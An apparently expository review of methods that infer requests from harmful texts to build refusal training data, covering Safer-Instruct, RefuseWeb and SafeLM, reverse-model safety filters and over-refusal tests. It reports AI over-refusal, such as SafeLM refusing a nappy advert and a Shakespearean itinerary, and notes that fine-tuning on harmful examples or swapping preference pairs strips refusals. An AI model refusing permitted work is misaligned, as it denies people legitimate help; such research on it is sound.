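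In one safety filter, GPT-3.5 first screens the user's request. If the request passes, the chatbot answers it, and a time-reversed model generates several requests that could have led to the answer. GPT-3.5 screens these too, and the system blocks the answer if more than a set number are rejected.

The researchers tested this on disguised harmful requests that GPT-3.5 had missed, and on safe requests that are hard to recognise as safe. The table gives results for the versions without instruction training.

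| Threshold | Harmful missed, ordinary order | Safe blocked, ordinary order | Harmful missed, reversed order | Safe blocked, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 53% | 0% |
| 4 | 56% | 12% | 65% | 0% |
| 6 | 71% | 6% | 69% | 0% |

A higher threshold requires more of the guesses to be harmful before the system blocks an answer, so it blocks fewer safe requests but misses more harmful ones. The reversed model blocked none of the difficult safe requests, though at the lowest threshold it blocked 8 per cent of the easy ones. The threshold lets the operator choose how cautious to be. The instruction to give the most harmful request fixes that choice in advance and discards information about how many other readings there were.

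Yerram and colleagues also found that the direction of scoring matters when ranking medical documents by how well they answer a question. Ranking by the probability of each document given the question scored 3.9 out of 100, while ranking by the probability of the question given each document scored between 42 and 48. A long technical document has many details that a short question doesn't help predict, so its probability given the question depends largely on how predictable the document is in general.

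A builder who applies one likelihood threshold to many texts faces the same problem. A standard letter of complaint may pass with a vague or mistaken request because its phrases are predictable, while a list of unusual surnames may fail even with the correct request. It would help to subtract the text's average log-likelihood without a request from its average log-likelihood with one, since the difference measures how much the request improves the prediction. The builder could also score each text with a request inferred for a different text, and set the threshold so that most of these mismatched pairs fail.

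Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, built on this work with a model that they trained on 435 billion tokens in reverse order. They combine the two directions, with a number λ between 0 and 1 to set the weight of each:

score = (1 − λ) log p(text | request) + λ log p(request | text)

By Bayes' rule, this equals

log p(text | request) + λ log p(request) − λ log p(text)

Yin and colleagues use the score to choose among several answers to one question. The request is then the same for every answer, and the last term penalizes answers that would be probable whatever the question. In a 30-problem mathematics competition, choosing among 64 answers this way raised one model's accuracy from 16.7 to 23.3 per cent, or two more problems solved. They did not test the score as a safety filter.

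A dataset builder does the opposite and chooses among several requests for one text. The last term is then the same for every candidate, and the remaining terms form the regularized rule for choosing a request, with λ as the weight on the prior. In practice the two rules may give different rankings, because the forward and reverse models are trained separately and their probabilities need not obey Bayes' rule exactly.

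### Good scores for bad requests

A request to repeat the text gives it an almost perfect likelihood, and quoting even one sentence can be enough to pass a threshold. Suppose a mistaken request gives a 150-token text an average log-likelihood of −2.2 per token, so it fails a threshold of −2. If the request also quotes the first 30 tokens, their average might rise to −0.05. The overall average is then (30 × −0.05 + 120 × −2.2) / 150, or −1.77, and the request passes, although it explains the other 120 tokens no better than before.

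A newly generated text can be misleading for the same reason, because a model tends to reuse whatever the request contains. A builder can look for long passages that appear in both the request and the text and leave them out of the score. But discarding every request that contains part of the text would be a mistake, since people do paste drafts into a chatbot and ask it to correct or extend them.

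A search for the highest likelihood can also favour gibberish over the real request. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) took 371 short questions with known answers and searched for ten-token prompts that made each answer as likely as possible. Many of the resulting prompts made the answer far more probable than the real question did, but they were mostly unreadable. Adding a prior over questions did not fix this when the search started from random tokens. For the answer "Roger Federer", one result was "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel", which includes most of the surname.

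The researchers got readable questions by sampling from the posterior instead. They started with a reverse model's guess, then repeatedly proposed replacing, inserting or deleting tokens. They accepted or rejected each change based largely on how it affected the likelihood multiplied by the prior. A judge model preferred the resulting question to those from three search methods in 329 of the 371 cases. The answers were slightly less probable under these questions than under the real ones, so ranking by likelihood alone would have favoured the gibberish.

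A question can be readable and have the right answer but still not be the one somebody asked. For the answer "Roger Federer", the original question was who had won the most Wimbledon singles titles, while the sampled question was "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". The answer fits both, so a round-trip check that uses only the answer cannot show which question was the original.

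The letter to the former partner has the same problem. If it is 150 tokens long, the average scores of all four requests would be within 0.006 of one another under the relative likelihoods in the invented example, so any practical threshold would accept or reject all four together. New texts would not distinguish the stalker's request from the novelist's, since both would produce threatening letters, and a judge could truthfully say the original matches either request. A round-trip check can rule out the cake recipe, but the builder needs a prior, or evidence from outside the text, to choose between the stalker and the novelist.

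## Two safety datasets built from harmful texts

Researchers built the refusal datasets Safer-Instruct and RefuseWeb by working back from harmful texts to requests. Safer-Instruct keeps the harmful text in the training example as a bad answer, while RefuseWeb takes only the subject of the request from it and leaves the text out. Neither project used a round-trip check.

### How Safer-Instruct works

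Shi and colleagues collected 22,217 texts in four categories, which they based on OpenAI's moderation policies. The hate speech came from a research collection of annotated comments. The sexual content came from a Reddit forum for erotic stories, and the texts about illegal activities from two Reddit forums for illegal and unethical tips. The self-harm texts came from Twitter and from two more Reddit forums, r/SuicideWatch and r/Depression. The researchers turned the texts into training examples in four steps:

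1. The reverse model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that they had fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations, writes a request for each text.
2. GPT-4 reads the request without the text and answers one question, "Is the instruction above safe to answer?" The method keeps the request only if GPT-4 answers no.
3. GPT-4 answers the remaining requests and then judges its own answers. The method keeps only those that GPT-4 considers safe. In a second version of the dataset, every request gets the same answer instead: "Sorry, but I can't assist with that."
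4. The source text becomes the rejected answer, an example of how a model should not reply.

Fewer than half of the texts made it through.

| Category | Texts | Examples kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5,004 | 3,274 | 65% |
| Illegal activities | 4,198 | 2,384 | 57% |
| Sexual content | 4,411 | 2,149 | 49% |
| Self-harm | 8,604 | 2,447 | 28% |
| Total | 22,217 | 10,254 | 46% |

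Shi and colleagues do not separate the requests that GPT-4 called safe from those it failed to answer safely. If most of the losses were requests that GPT-4 called safe, then the reverse model often wrote harmless-looking requests for harmful texts. Shi and colleagues also warn that their dataset may lean towards the kinds of request common in the ChatGPT conversations used to train the reverse model.

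The filter also determines which readings of a text stay in the dataset. The invented letter to a former partner had a 13 per cent chance of being a real threat. Suppose a reverse model wrote one request for each of 100 such letters, in proportion to the posterior. About 13 requests would be for real threats, and the rest would be for novels, moderators' samples and translations. A filter that keeps only unsafe requests would leave just the 13 for real threats, but each would still have only a 13 per cent chance of matching the purpose its letter was written for.

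This is not a problem for the refusals, because a request for a real threat should be refused whether or not it led to that particular letter. But the filter discards the harmless requests that could have produced the same text, and a model needs to see those to learn the difference between a stalker and a novelist.

The remaining requests average 63 tokens, about four fifths of the source texts' average of 79. The reverse model probably copied many of the texts' details into the requests, as GPT-3.5 did when it had only one answer to work from.

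### Posts that nobody asked for

A method that assumes every text answers a request will be wrong about some texts in the self-harm category. Shi and colleagues define the category as content that encourages self-harm or gives instructions for it, but they also include texts in which people say they are harming themselves or intend to. Someone who writes such a post on r/SuicideWatch is describing their own situation without having been asked to, and is probably hoping for a reply.

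The reverse model has to write a request even for a post by someone who feels hopeless. It might write "Write a diary entry by someone who has lost hope", or something closer to a message from the person who posted. GPT-4 would probably call many such requests safe to answer, which may be why only 28 per cent of the self-harm texts were kept.

Some of the surviving pairs could teach a model to behave badly. If an inferred request sounds like a person in distress, the second version of the dataset pairs it with "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." A flat refusal is a poor reply to someone who is thinking about suicide. GPT-4's own answers might be better, but Shi and colleagues found that many were the same short apology, which they criticise for leaving users without guidance. Anyone building a dataset from posts like these should at least separate posts that encourage self-harm from posts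 that describe it before inferring any requests. The posts may also contain personal information, and Shi and colleagues require anyone who wants the data to sign an agreement on its use.

The other categories fit the method better. People also post erotic stories unasked, but a request for such a story is easy to imagine. For illegal activities, the researchers used the most upvoted comments as well as the posts. A comment replies to something another person wrote, so a real question may sometimes have appeared directly above the text.

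One of the researchers reviewed 200 examples and found that 99 per cent of the safe answers were correct, all the source texts were inappropriate as answers, and 96 per cent of the examples passed on every count. But a source text could count as inappropriate either because it was harmful or because it was unrelated to the request. Shi and colleagues write that none of the source texts were "appropriate or in line with the provided instructions". They probably mean that no decent assistant would give such an answer. If they mean it literally, the texts do not answer the requests, and the reverse model failed at its stated objective. A simple likelihood threshold could have shown whether the texts answer the requests.

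### Training on the examples

Shi and colleagues used the dataset to train Alpaca, an early open chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Half of the 9,000 training examples came from Safer-Instruct, and the rest were ordinary requests with helpful answers. For each ordinary request, the rejected answer was a safe answer taken at random from Safer-Instruct, often a refusal. The model therefore learned to refuse the Safer-Instruct requests but not the ordinary ones. The researchers explain that training on the safety half alone would have made the model reject too many requests.

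Half is a large share for safety data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* reports that a similar model can become substantially safer when just 3 per cent of its training examples, a few hundred in all, are about safety. The percentages aren't directly comparable because that work used a different training method, but they suggest that a builder may need far fewer inferred requests than a reverse model can supply.

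The training had two stages. Alpaca first learned to produce the preferred answers by ordinary fine-tuning. Then the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which also makes use of the rejected answers. For each example, DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ( β [ log (p(good | request) / p₀(good | request)) − log (p(bad | request) / p₀(bad | request)) ] )

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is a fixed copy from before this stage, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, which was 0.1 here, controls how strongly the training holds the model to the fixed copy. The loss falls when the good answer becomes more probable than it was at the start, relative to the bad one. With Safer-Instruct, the bad answer is the harmful text that the builder began with. (Anyone who swapped the two answers could use the same data to train a harmful model, as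 Shi and colleagues point out.)

They tested the models on 300 requests from each of three sources: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a safety test called BeaverTails, and Safer-Instruct requests kept out of training. People wrote the Anthropic requests, while the BeaverTails ones come partly from people and partly from GPT-3.5. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged safe.

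| Model | Anthropic | BeaverTails | Safer-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 48.0 | 53.0 | 17.7 |
| Alpaca trained on Anthropic data | 86.0 | 81.7 | 47.7 |
| Alpaca trained on Safer-Instruct, GPT-4's answers | 94.7 | 90.0 | 73.0 |
| Alpaca trained on Safer-Instruct, standard apology | 94.7 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| GPT-4 | 99.3 | 100 | 59.7 |

The result for the Anthropic requests is the best evidence for the method. A model trained on inferred requests answered human-written requests safely more often than a model trained on 9,000 examples from the same source as the test. Inferred requests can therefore be useful even if nobody checks that they explain their texts.

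However, the two training stages contributed very differently. These are the percentages of safe answers to the Anthropic requests after each stage:

| Training data | After ordinary fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Safer-Instruct, GPT-4's answers | 79.7 | 94.7 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, which uses only the request and the good answer, the Safer-Instruct model was less safe than the one trained on Anthropic's data. It became the safer of the two only after DPO, which also uses the source text as the bad answer. Shi and colleagues suggest that DPO added little with Anthropic's data because the same model had probably written both answers in each pair, making them too similar. In Safer-Instruct, people on the internet wrote the bad answers and GPT-4 wrote the good ones. These answers differ more, but some of the difference is only in style, so a model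 could reduce its loss partly by learning to avoid the style of Reddit posts. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using real harmful texts as bad answers than for the quality of the inferred requests.

The version with the standard apology scored highest among the Alpaca models, which is unsurprising because a model that refused everything would score close to 100 per cent on a test like this. Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's answers were less effective because some were harmful, or because GPT-4 often answered a safe version of a malicious request, which may have taught Alpaca that answering was acceptable.

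Safer-Instruct did not measure over-refusal directly. The closest evidence comes from MT-Bench, a set of general questions that GPT-4 scores out of 10. Alpaca scored 4.43 before safety training, and 4.78 and 4.63 after training on the two versions of the Safer-Instruct data. The model trained on Anthropic's data fell to 3.03, partly because it refused harmless requests. For example, it would not imagine being a tree being cut down by loggers, whereas the Safer-Instruct model at least attempted the question. So MT-Bench can detect severe over-refusal, and training on the Safer-Instruct data did not cause it.

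But few requests in MT-Bench resemble harmful ones, and the same was true of the helpful half of the training data. In training, requests on dangerous subjects almost always came from Safer-Instruct and had safe answers, often refusals. The model therefore had little chance to learn that some requests on dangerous subjects deserve help. A better test would include such requests, for example a novelist asking for a threatening letter.

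### GPT-4's failures on the dataset's own requests

GPT-4 gave safe answers to almost all the Anthropic and BeaverTails requests but to only 59.7 per cent (179 of 300) of the Safer-Instruct ones. When Claude 3 judged the same test, the figure was 49.8 per cent. Shi and colleagues found the low rates surprising because GPT-4 had itself labelled such requests unsafe to answer. They conclude that inferring requests from harmful texts could automatically reveal a model's weaknesses.

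That is plausible, because GPT-4's developers had probably trained it on requests much like those in the two older tests, and a reverse model working from Reddit posts would produce less familiar ones. But the low score could also have come from the judge, the labels or the requests. Either way, the result would be weak evidence about current models, since the version of GPT-4 tested dates from June 2023.

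Shi and colleagues write in an appendix that GPT-4, their judge, wrongly flagged many safe answers when the user's request contained hate speech. They then instructed it to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, which appeared to help, but they do not report how many errors remained. The instructions also list "Controversial Topics, Politics" among 14 kinds of violation, so GPT-4 might have flagged a responsible answer about a hateful subject. Claude 3 used the same instructions, so its agreement with GPT-4 does not rule out a problem with them.

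GPT-4 judged 96.7 per cent of the answers to the same requests safe when they came from the model trained on the standard apology. If most of these answers were apologies, the judge rarely flagged a flat refusal, even when the request contained hate speech. Most of GPT-4's flagged answers must therefore have contained more than a refusal. They may have been harmful, or may have repeated the request's language while arguing against it.

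The labels are a weaker explanation. GPT-4 had to say yes or no after reading only the request, but some risky requests have a safe answer. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) later proposed a training method based on this point, which judges whether the output is safe instead of deciding from the request whether to refuse. A model trained this way can answer a question about biology or computer security in general terms and leave out the dangerous details. The possibility of a safe answer may explain why GPT-4 answered requests that it had labelled unsafe, but not why the judge then flagged the answers.

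The requests may also have been unusual. If an inferred request repeats much of an abusive text, almost any answer that engages with it will contain abusive material. A person who wanted such a text would probably have typed a shorter request, which GPT-4 might have been more likely to refuse.

It is also unclear whether the test requests had passed the filter on GPT-4's answers. The dataset was supposed to include only examples that GPT-4 had already answered in a way it judged safe, and the human reviewer approved 99 per cent of those answers. If the test requests had passed the filter, GPT-4 must have answered every one of them safely once and then failed on 40 per cent at the next attempt. Random variation between answers and the change in the judge's instructions could each explain part of that. If the test requests had not passed the filter, they were not a fair sample of the dataset.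 The safety rate of 59.7 per cent is therefore not a reliable guide to how often GPT-4 gave harmful answers. Someone would have to read the 121 flagged answers to find out.

### How RefuseWeb works

Maini and colleagues wanted to teach a model refusal during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, mostly from the web. Most developers add refusals only afterwards. The researchers took harmful texts from FineWeb, a large web crawl, and rated them from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Texts with detailed references to illegal activities score 4, for example, and texts with hate speech or violent threats score 5. Their RefuseWeb dataset uses texts that scored 4 or 5.

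Two automatic classifiers rated each text. Maini and colleagues used the higher rating to miss fewer harmful texts, though this also gave more harmless texts high ratings. On test data, the combined system found 75 per cent of the texts that GPT-4o-mini had rated 3 or higher. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that it also tended to overrate texts that deserved a 0.

Because most web pages are harmless, even a low rate of false alarms can put many harmless pages in the selection. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 pages are harmful, and that the classifiers give a high rating to 75 of them and to 1 per cent of the other 9,900. The selection would then contain 75 harmful pages and 99 harmless ones. These rates are invented except for the 75 per cent, which applies to a lower threshold. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a related classifier released by the SafeLM team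 and found that it wrongly flagged about one in eight safe answers from a language model.

In one such mistake, a model that Maini and colleagues tried but did not use for the final ratings gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses. The article joked about a glowing ball in the sky that emits radiation, and the model's stated reasons were self-harm and radiation exposure.

A language model then turned each selected text into a dialogue. Its instructions appear in an appendix, and the part about the request reads: "User should make a request containing problematic elements from the original text". The instructions give eight example categories of harm, including fraud, malware and harassment. They require the assistant to acknowledge the request, decline it politely, explain the problem and suggest an alternative where appropriate. They do not require the original text to be a possible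 answer to the request.

This condition is much weaker than those in other methods for inferring requests. Suppose the web page is a newspaper report about a man who went to prison for sending threatening letters, and it quotes one of them. Someone who wanted this text from a chatbot would ask for a summary of the trial. A request with problematic elements might be "Help me write a letter like this to my ex", which the report does not answer. Such a request may be enough for teaching refusals, but it is a new harmful request on the page's subject, not a reconstruction of the request behind the page.

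The same model writes the request and the refusal together, so the decision to refuse is made before the request is written. Safer-Instruct at least has GPT-4 judge the request separately. If a harmless page gets into RefuseWeb by mistake, the model can follow its instructions either by inventing a harmful request that has little to do with the page or by writing a harmless request and refusing it anyway. The second kind of example would teach over-refusal directly. Nobody has reported how common such examples are.

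To make the dialogues more varied, Maini and colleagues replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher. They also had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite the dialogues as "moral education data", articles that explain the ethical principle behind each refusal.

### What RefuseWeb added to SafeLM

Maini and colleagues trained SafeLM on all this material. It has 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. To see what each kind of data contributed, they trained a series of versions, each adding one more kind. Attack success is the percentage of harmful requests a model complied with.

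| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only texts rated 0 | 43.8% |
| + texts rated 1 to 3, rephrased with explanations of the harm | 33.6% |
| + RefuseWeb | 25.1% |
| + moral education | 20.0% |

Adding RefuseWeb lowered attack success by 8.5 percentage points. Marking harmful passages with a special tag lowered it further, to about 8 per cent. Removing harmful texts without replacing them made the model less safe, possibly because it then had no training in how to respond to them.

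The researchers measured all these rates after an extra round of training on school mathematics problems. Before that, each model had received the same instruction training, which included ordinary safety data, and the models compared at that stage all complied with almost no harmful requests. Further training on harmless material is known to weaken refusals, and differences that were not visible in the earlier tests appeared after the mathematics round. The 8.5 points therefore measure how much better the refusals lasted, and do not show that a model needs RefuseWeb to learn to refuse.

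They also don't show that the inferred requests caused the improvement. The researchers compared training with and without RefuseWeb, so the benefit could have come from the requests, the refusals, the explanations, or simply more text about harmful subjects. The size of the benefit may also depend on the order in which they added the data. Some of the protection evidently doesn't require a request, because the moral education articles lowered attack success by another 5.1 points without containing any exchange between a user and an assistant. Maini and colleagues describe this as the largest gain, although RefuseWeb's was larger in their own figures.

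Fine-tuning can also weaken SafeLM's protection. The original model complied with almost no harmful requests put to it directly, but Li and colleagues found that it complied with more than 75 per cent of harmful requests after they fine-tuned it on harmful examples.

### Whether SafeLM refuses too much

Maini and colleagues tested for over-refusal with 300 requests from PHTest, a collection of harmless requests that touch on controversial or dangerous subjects. GPT-4o-mini classified each response as helpful, unhelpful, a partial refusal or a full refusal. SafeLM did at least as well as a model with standard pretraining, and the researchers conclude that their method does not seem to cause over-refusal. In their introduction, however, they mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal".

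Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They compared SafeLM with a baseline of the same size and design, and with a model trained by their own method, which inserts short safety judgements into the pretraining text. They used 300 ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, a general test of how well models follow instructions, with SafeLM's own judging instructions and a newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini. They report these percentages in an appendix:

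| Model | Helpful answers | Wins against a reference model | IFEval, strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.67 | 23.33 | 27.36 |
| SafeLM | 88.66 | 38 | 13.12 |
| Model with safety judgements | 96.00 | 22.33 | 28.10 |

SafeLM gave 15 fewer helpful answers than the baseline out of 300, a modest gap but probably not due to chance alone. Li and colleagues blame "severe overrefusal" for this and for the much bigger gap on IFEval. In one of their two examples, SafeLM refused to write an itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style without commas, saying that the style was not culturally appropriate. In the other, it refused to write an advertisement for nappies because the product was for children. Both refusals give a reason and offer an alternative, much as RefuseWeb's instructions require, though refusals in other safety datasets often look similar.

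In the third column, SafeLM won far more comparisons than either of the other models, which is hard to reconcile with severe over-refusal. When it did answer, its answers seem to have been better. Over-refusal may not be the main reason for the IFEval gap. SafeLM and the baseline had different instruction training, and the baseline may have learned more from its training about obeying precise constraints.

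Both findings could be correct, because the two groups used different tests and different judges. PHTest contains requests that sound harmful, while most of the AlpacaEval requests do not. Still, it would be strange for a model to handle the difficult requests well but refuse a harmless one, such as advertising nappies. Both models in the PHTest experiment may have refused fairly often. They had the same safety training after pretraining, which could have hidden any effect of the pretraining data.

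Neither comparison isolates the effect of the inferred requests. In the PHTest experiment, the two models differed in every change Maini and colleagues made to pretraining, including the rephrased texts, the moral education articles and the tags. In the other experiment, SafeLM was also trained on six times as much pretraining text as the baseline and on different instruction data. Each group was also testing its own method and got favourable results. A fairer test would compare two models that differed only in whether RefuseWeb's requests were inferred or real.

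### When to introduce refusal data

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied how long a model trains on this kind of data. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, beginning with safe text only. One model received the SafeLM data, including RefuseWeb, from the start, another after 20 per cent of pretraining and a third after 60 per cent. A fourth never received it.

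The best point in pretraining to start using the safety data depended on how the models generated their answers. With ordinary sampling, the models that started getting the data after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining were the safest before any further training, and the model that never got it was the least safe. After mathematics training, starting at about 20 per cent worked best. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language and facts before it learns about safety.

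Tagging harmful passages from the beginning of training worked better with SafeBeam, a text generation method that uses the tags. At each step, SafeBeam discards the half of the candidate continuations that are most likely to lead to a tag, according to the model. This depends on the model strongly associating the tag with harmful content, and models trained with tags from the beginning had the most time to learn that association.

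The experiment also provides some evidence that RefuseWeb is not a major cause of over-refusal. If it were, longer exposure should have made the models less compliant with harmless requests. But with ordinary sampling, the models that received the data at the start or after 20 per cent complied with slightly more harmless Alpaca requests than those that received it later or not at all. With SafeBeam, early exposure raised refusals modestly, but a larger share of the remaining answers were helpful.

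This is evidence, though not decisive, that RefuseWeb did not cause SafeLM's unnecessary refusals. Models that started early also saw more of the rephrased texts, which discuss sensitive subjects without refusing anything and might have offset the effect of the refusals. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that the models saw different amounts of safety data, but argue that timing must also matter because more data did not consistently make a model safer. All five of them had worked on SafeLM, so a replication by another group would be useful.

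### Other possible causes of over-refusal

The wording of the refusals may matter as much as that of the requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on three kinds of refusal: a bare statement that the model will not help, an explanation without such a statement, and the two together. It tests the models on harmful requests and on requests that only seem harmful. Safer-Instruct's standard apology is a bare statement, whereas RefuseWeb's instructions call for both a statement and an explanation. A comparison between the two datasets would therefore mix the effect of the requests with that of the refusals.

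The requests could still be at fault, as *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains. A model trained to refuse harmful requests learns to associate refusal with any wording those requests share, including harmless wording. It may then refuse a harmless request that contains the same words. For instance, if a dataset is made from web pages and many of them are blog posts, the inferred requests might often ask for a blog post. The model could then learn to refuse requests that contain "write a blog post", unless the training data also included plenty of requests for blog posts that it should fulfill.

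## How inferred requests differ from real ones

A dataset of requests inferred from harmful texts is likely to be skewed in six ways. The reverse model, which infers a request from each text, produces requests even for texts that nobody requested. It makes harmful purposes more explicit than people do, copies details from the text, and writes common kinds of request in place of rare ones. It works only from texts that exist and pass the dataset builder's filters, and it has no access to the conversation or documents that surrounded the real request.

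No published study seems to compare inferred harmful requests with the real requests for the same texts. The evidence comes from machine translation, harmless instructions and tests of how models react to wording.

### What translation systems learn from synthetic sources

Back-translated source sentences correspond to inferred requests, and researchers can compare them with sentences that people wrote. In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2018) tried several ways of generating English sources for 24 million German sentences. They used beam search, which looks for the most probable translation, and sampling, which picks each word at random according to its probability. They also tried sampling from only the ten most likely words at each step, and deleted, blanked out and shuffled words in the beam search output.

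They used a simple language model of real English to measure the perplexity of each kind of sentence, which is higher when the words are harder to predict. The BLEU scores are averages over five test sets for an English-to-German system.

| Training data | Perplexity of the English | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Real sentence pairs only | 75 | 31.0 |
| Real pairs + beam search | 72 | 31.8 |
| Real pairs + ten likeliest words | 87 | 32.9 |
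| Real pairs + unrestricted sampling | 500 | 33.5 |
| Real pairs + damaged beam search | 2,824 | 33.4 |

Beam search produced English about as predictable as real English, but it helped least. Edunov and colleagues suggest that because beam search always chooses the most likely wording, its sentences are too regular to cover the variety of real ones. Similarly, each inferred request might read naturally, and the set might match real requests on average but lack the unusual ones.

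Sampling restores variety but can add things that the text does not support. One sampled translation began with "Mr President", which was not in the German. The reverse system had probably picked this up from the European Parliament debates in its training data. In one example from *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), unrestricted sampling added an unrelated sentence, while restricted sampling gave an accurate translation with some variation. When Edunov and colleagues weakened the reverse system by cutting the real data from 5.2 million pairs to 80,000, beam search became more useful than sampling.

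Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, explain differently why damaged sentences work. They argue that the damage shows the system which sources are synthetic, so it can learn good German from those pairs without learning to expect machine-made English. They left the English intact and put a marker in front of it, which worked as well as the damage. In their English-to-French test, adding unmarked synthetic pairs lowered the average score from 32.8 to 29.2, while adding the same pairs with a marker raised it to 34.1. They ran each setting only once and suspect a fault in their set-up, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

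A system can also recognise synthetic sources without a marker. In *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019) trained a French-to-English system to identify the original language of each sentence pair. It was right for 83 per cent of its training sentences and 69 per cent of the test sentences. People had translated the test sentences, so the system could not have relied only on machine errors and must have used differences in subject matter or in the style of translated text.

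Such differences can make a test misleading. Bogoychev and Sennrich split six years of test data into French written by French speakers and French translated from English. Adding back-translated data raised BLEU by about four points on the translated French and lowered it by about two on the natural French. Human raters found the output on natural French about as accurate as before and more fluent, so part of the drop came from the metric. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) reports that the marker similarly helped on one half of the test set and hurt on the other.

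The ability to recognise synthetic inputs may be more harmful with refusal data than in translation. A translation system that recognises a synthetic source still learns from a real target sentence, but a refusal dataset has no real target text, and the model learns to react to the wording of the request. If every refusal in a dataset follows an inferred request and every helpful answer follows a request from a chat log, the model could learn to refuse whatever sounds like a reverse model's writing. It would do well on held-out inferred requests but might fail to refuse equally harmful requests in a real user's words.

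Synthetic sources can be nearly as useful as real ones, so this risk is not certain to materialise. Edunov and colleagues started with 640,000 real pairs and added either more real pairs or the same German sentences paired with synthetic English. The synthetic pairs gave 83 per cent of the improvement that the real pairs gave on news, and 67 per cent on mixed text. The Safer-Instruct model also refused many harmful requests that people had written, so what it learned was not limited to the style of its training data.

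### How refusals respond to wording

Researchers have several tests for whether a model reacts to the form of a request instead of its purpose. XSTest is a set of handwritten safe requests that look dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds, and OR-Bench extends the idea to about 80,000 prompts. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that has no harmful associations. Across eight open models, this lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2.

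They also added a single unrelated word, such as a slur or a sexual term, to harmless prompts that one of the models almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 points higher than when they added a neutral word. The experiment does not show how the models acquired this sensitivity, but it does show that one word can decide whether a model refuses, so unrepresentative vocabulary in refusal data could matter.

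The grammatical form of a request matters too. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to turn 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke a model into instructions. For example, a question about how to break into a house became an instruction to write a step-by-step guide to doing so. They then trained models on refusals of the questions, the instructions, or an equal mixture of both. The models trained only on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than the others did, although the questions and instructions covered the same subjects.

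A reverse model that reads a finished letter will usually write an instruction, such as "Write a letter". On this evidence, instructions are better to train on than questions. But people also describe a situation and ask what to do, or paste a draft and ask for comments. Bianchi and colleagues did not test whether refusals carry over to those forms.

Real requests can also cause over-refusal. When the researchers added all 2,000 safety instructions to 20,000 ordinary ones, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. The safety instructions were rephrased from people's questions, so a builder who finds over-refusal after training on inferred requests cannot assume that the inference caused it.

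Recent models do much better on these tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the older over-refusal tests as nearly saturated. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a separate classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of the prompts to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2 per cent. About three quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from the classifier, and changing the model's refusal data would not affect those blocks.

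### Requests for texts that nobody requested

The usual methods infer a request for every text, so they should fill a dataset with requests for the kind of writing people publish on their own. Someone who threatens a landlord on a forum has already written the post, but someone who asks a chatbot for help may want a private message that will never appear online. The dataset would therefore have many requests for angry posts and few for private threats.

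Nguyen and colleagues provide indirect evidence that web texts are unlike answers. They had a chatbot answer 10,000 instructions inferred from web texts, then compared its answers with those texts using MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are on a scale from 0 to 1. The web texts scored 0.03 against the chatbot's answers, while two separate samples of the answers scored 0.96 against each other.

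A low MAUVE score could arise because many of the texts did not answer the instructions, or because people and chatbots write differently even when they answer the same question. MAUVE does not separate these two causes, so how often reverse models invent requests for unrequested texts remains unmeasured.

As a result, the model will probably refuse too often when the text is only mildly harmful. For example, a tenant's furious but lawful complaint might lead it to refuse "Write an angry post about my landlord". The model could also miss harmful requests, because its training includes few of the private threats that people might actually ask for.

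### Purposes stated too openly

A reverse model may add a harmful purpose to the request because harmful texts often look as if they had one. People who want to cause harm have good reason to hide their purpose, so they may give none, invent an innocent one, or disguise the whole request. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) note in *WildGuard* that disguised requests are common in real conversations with chatbots. To make synthetic ones for their moderation dataset, they collected disguises from two public chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and applied two to seven of them to each plain request.

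When a harmful request is disguised, the answer is unlikely to preserve the disguise, so the request inferred from it will probably be plain. This helps the back-translation defence but is a drawback when inferred requests are used as training data. The open safety classifiers that Rao and colleagues tested detected plain harmful requests reasonably well but had trouble with disguised ones, and a model trained only on plain requests might have the same weakness.

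Models also have trouble writing requests whose purpose is unclear. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* includes instructions for grading a user's intent as benign, unclear or malicious. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests the same three cases with 115 sets of prompts. Within each set, the task stays the same and only the stated intent changes. The model that wrote the prompts often made the unclear ones too malicious or too benign, so a second model checked them, and the developers discarded sets that still failed after revision. The first model started from a neutral description of the task, but a reverse model that starts from a threatening letter would probably make the purpose too malicious more often than too benign.

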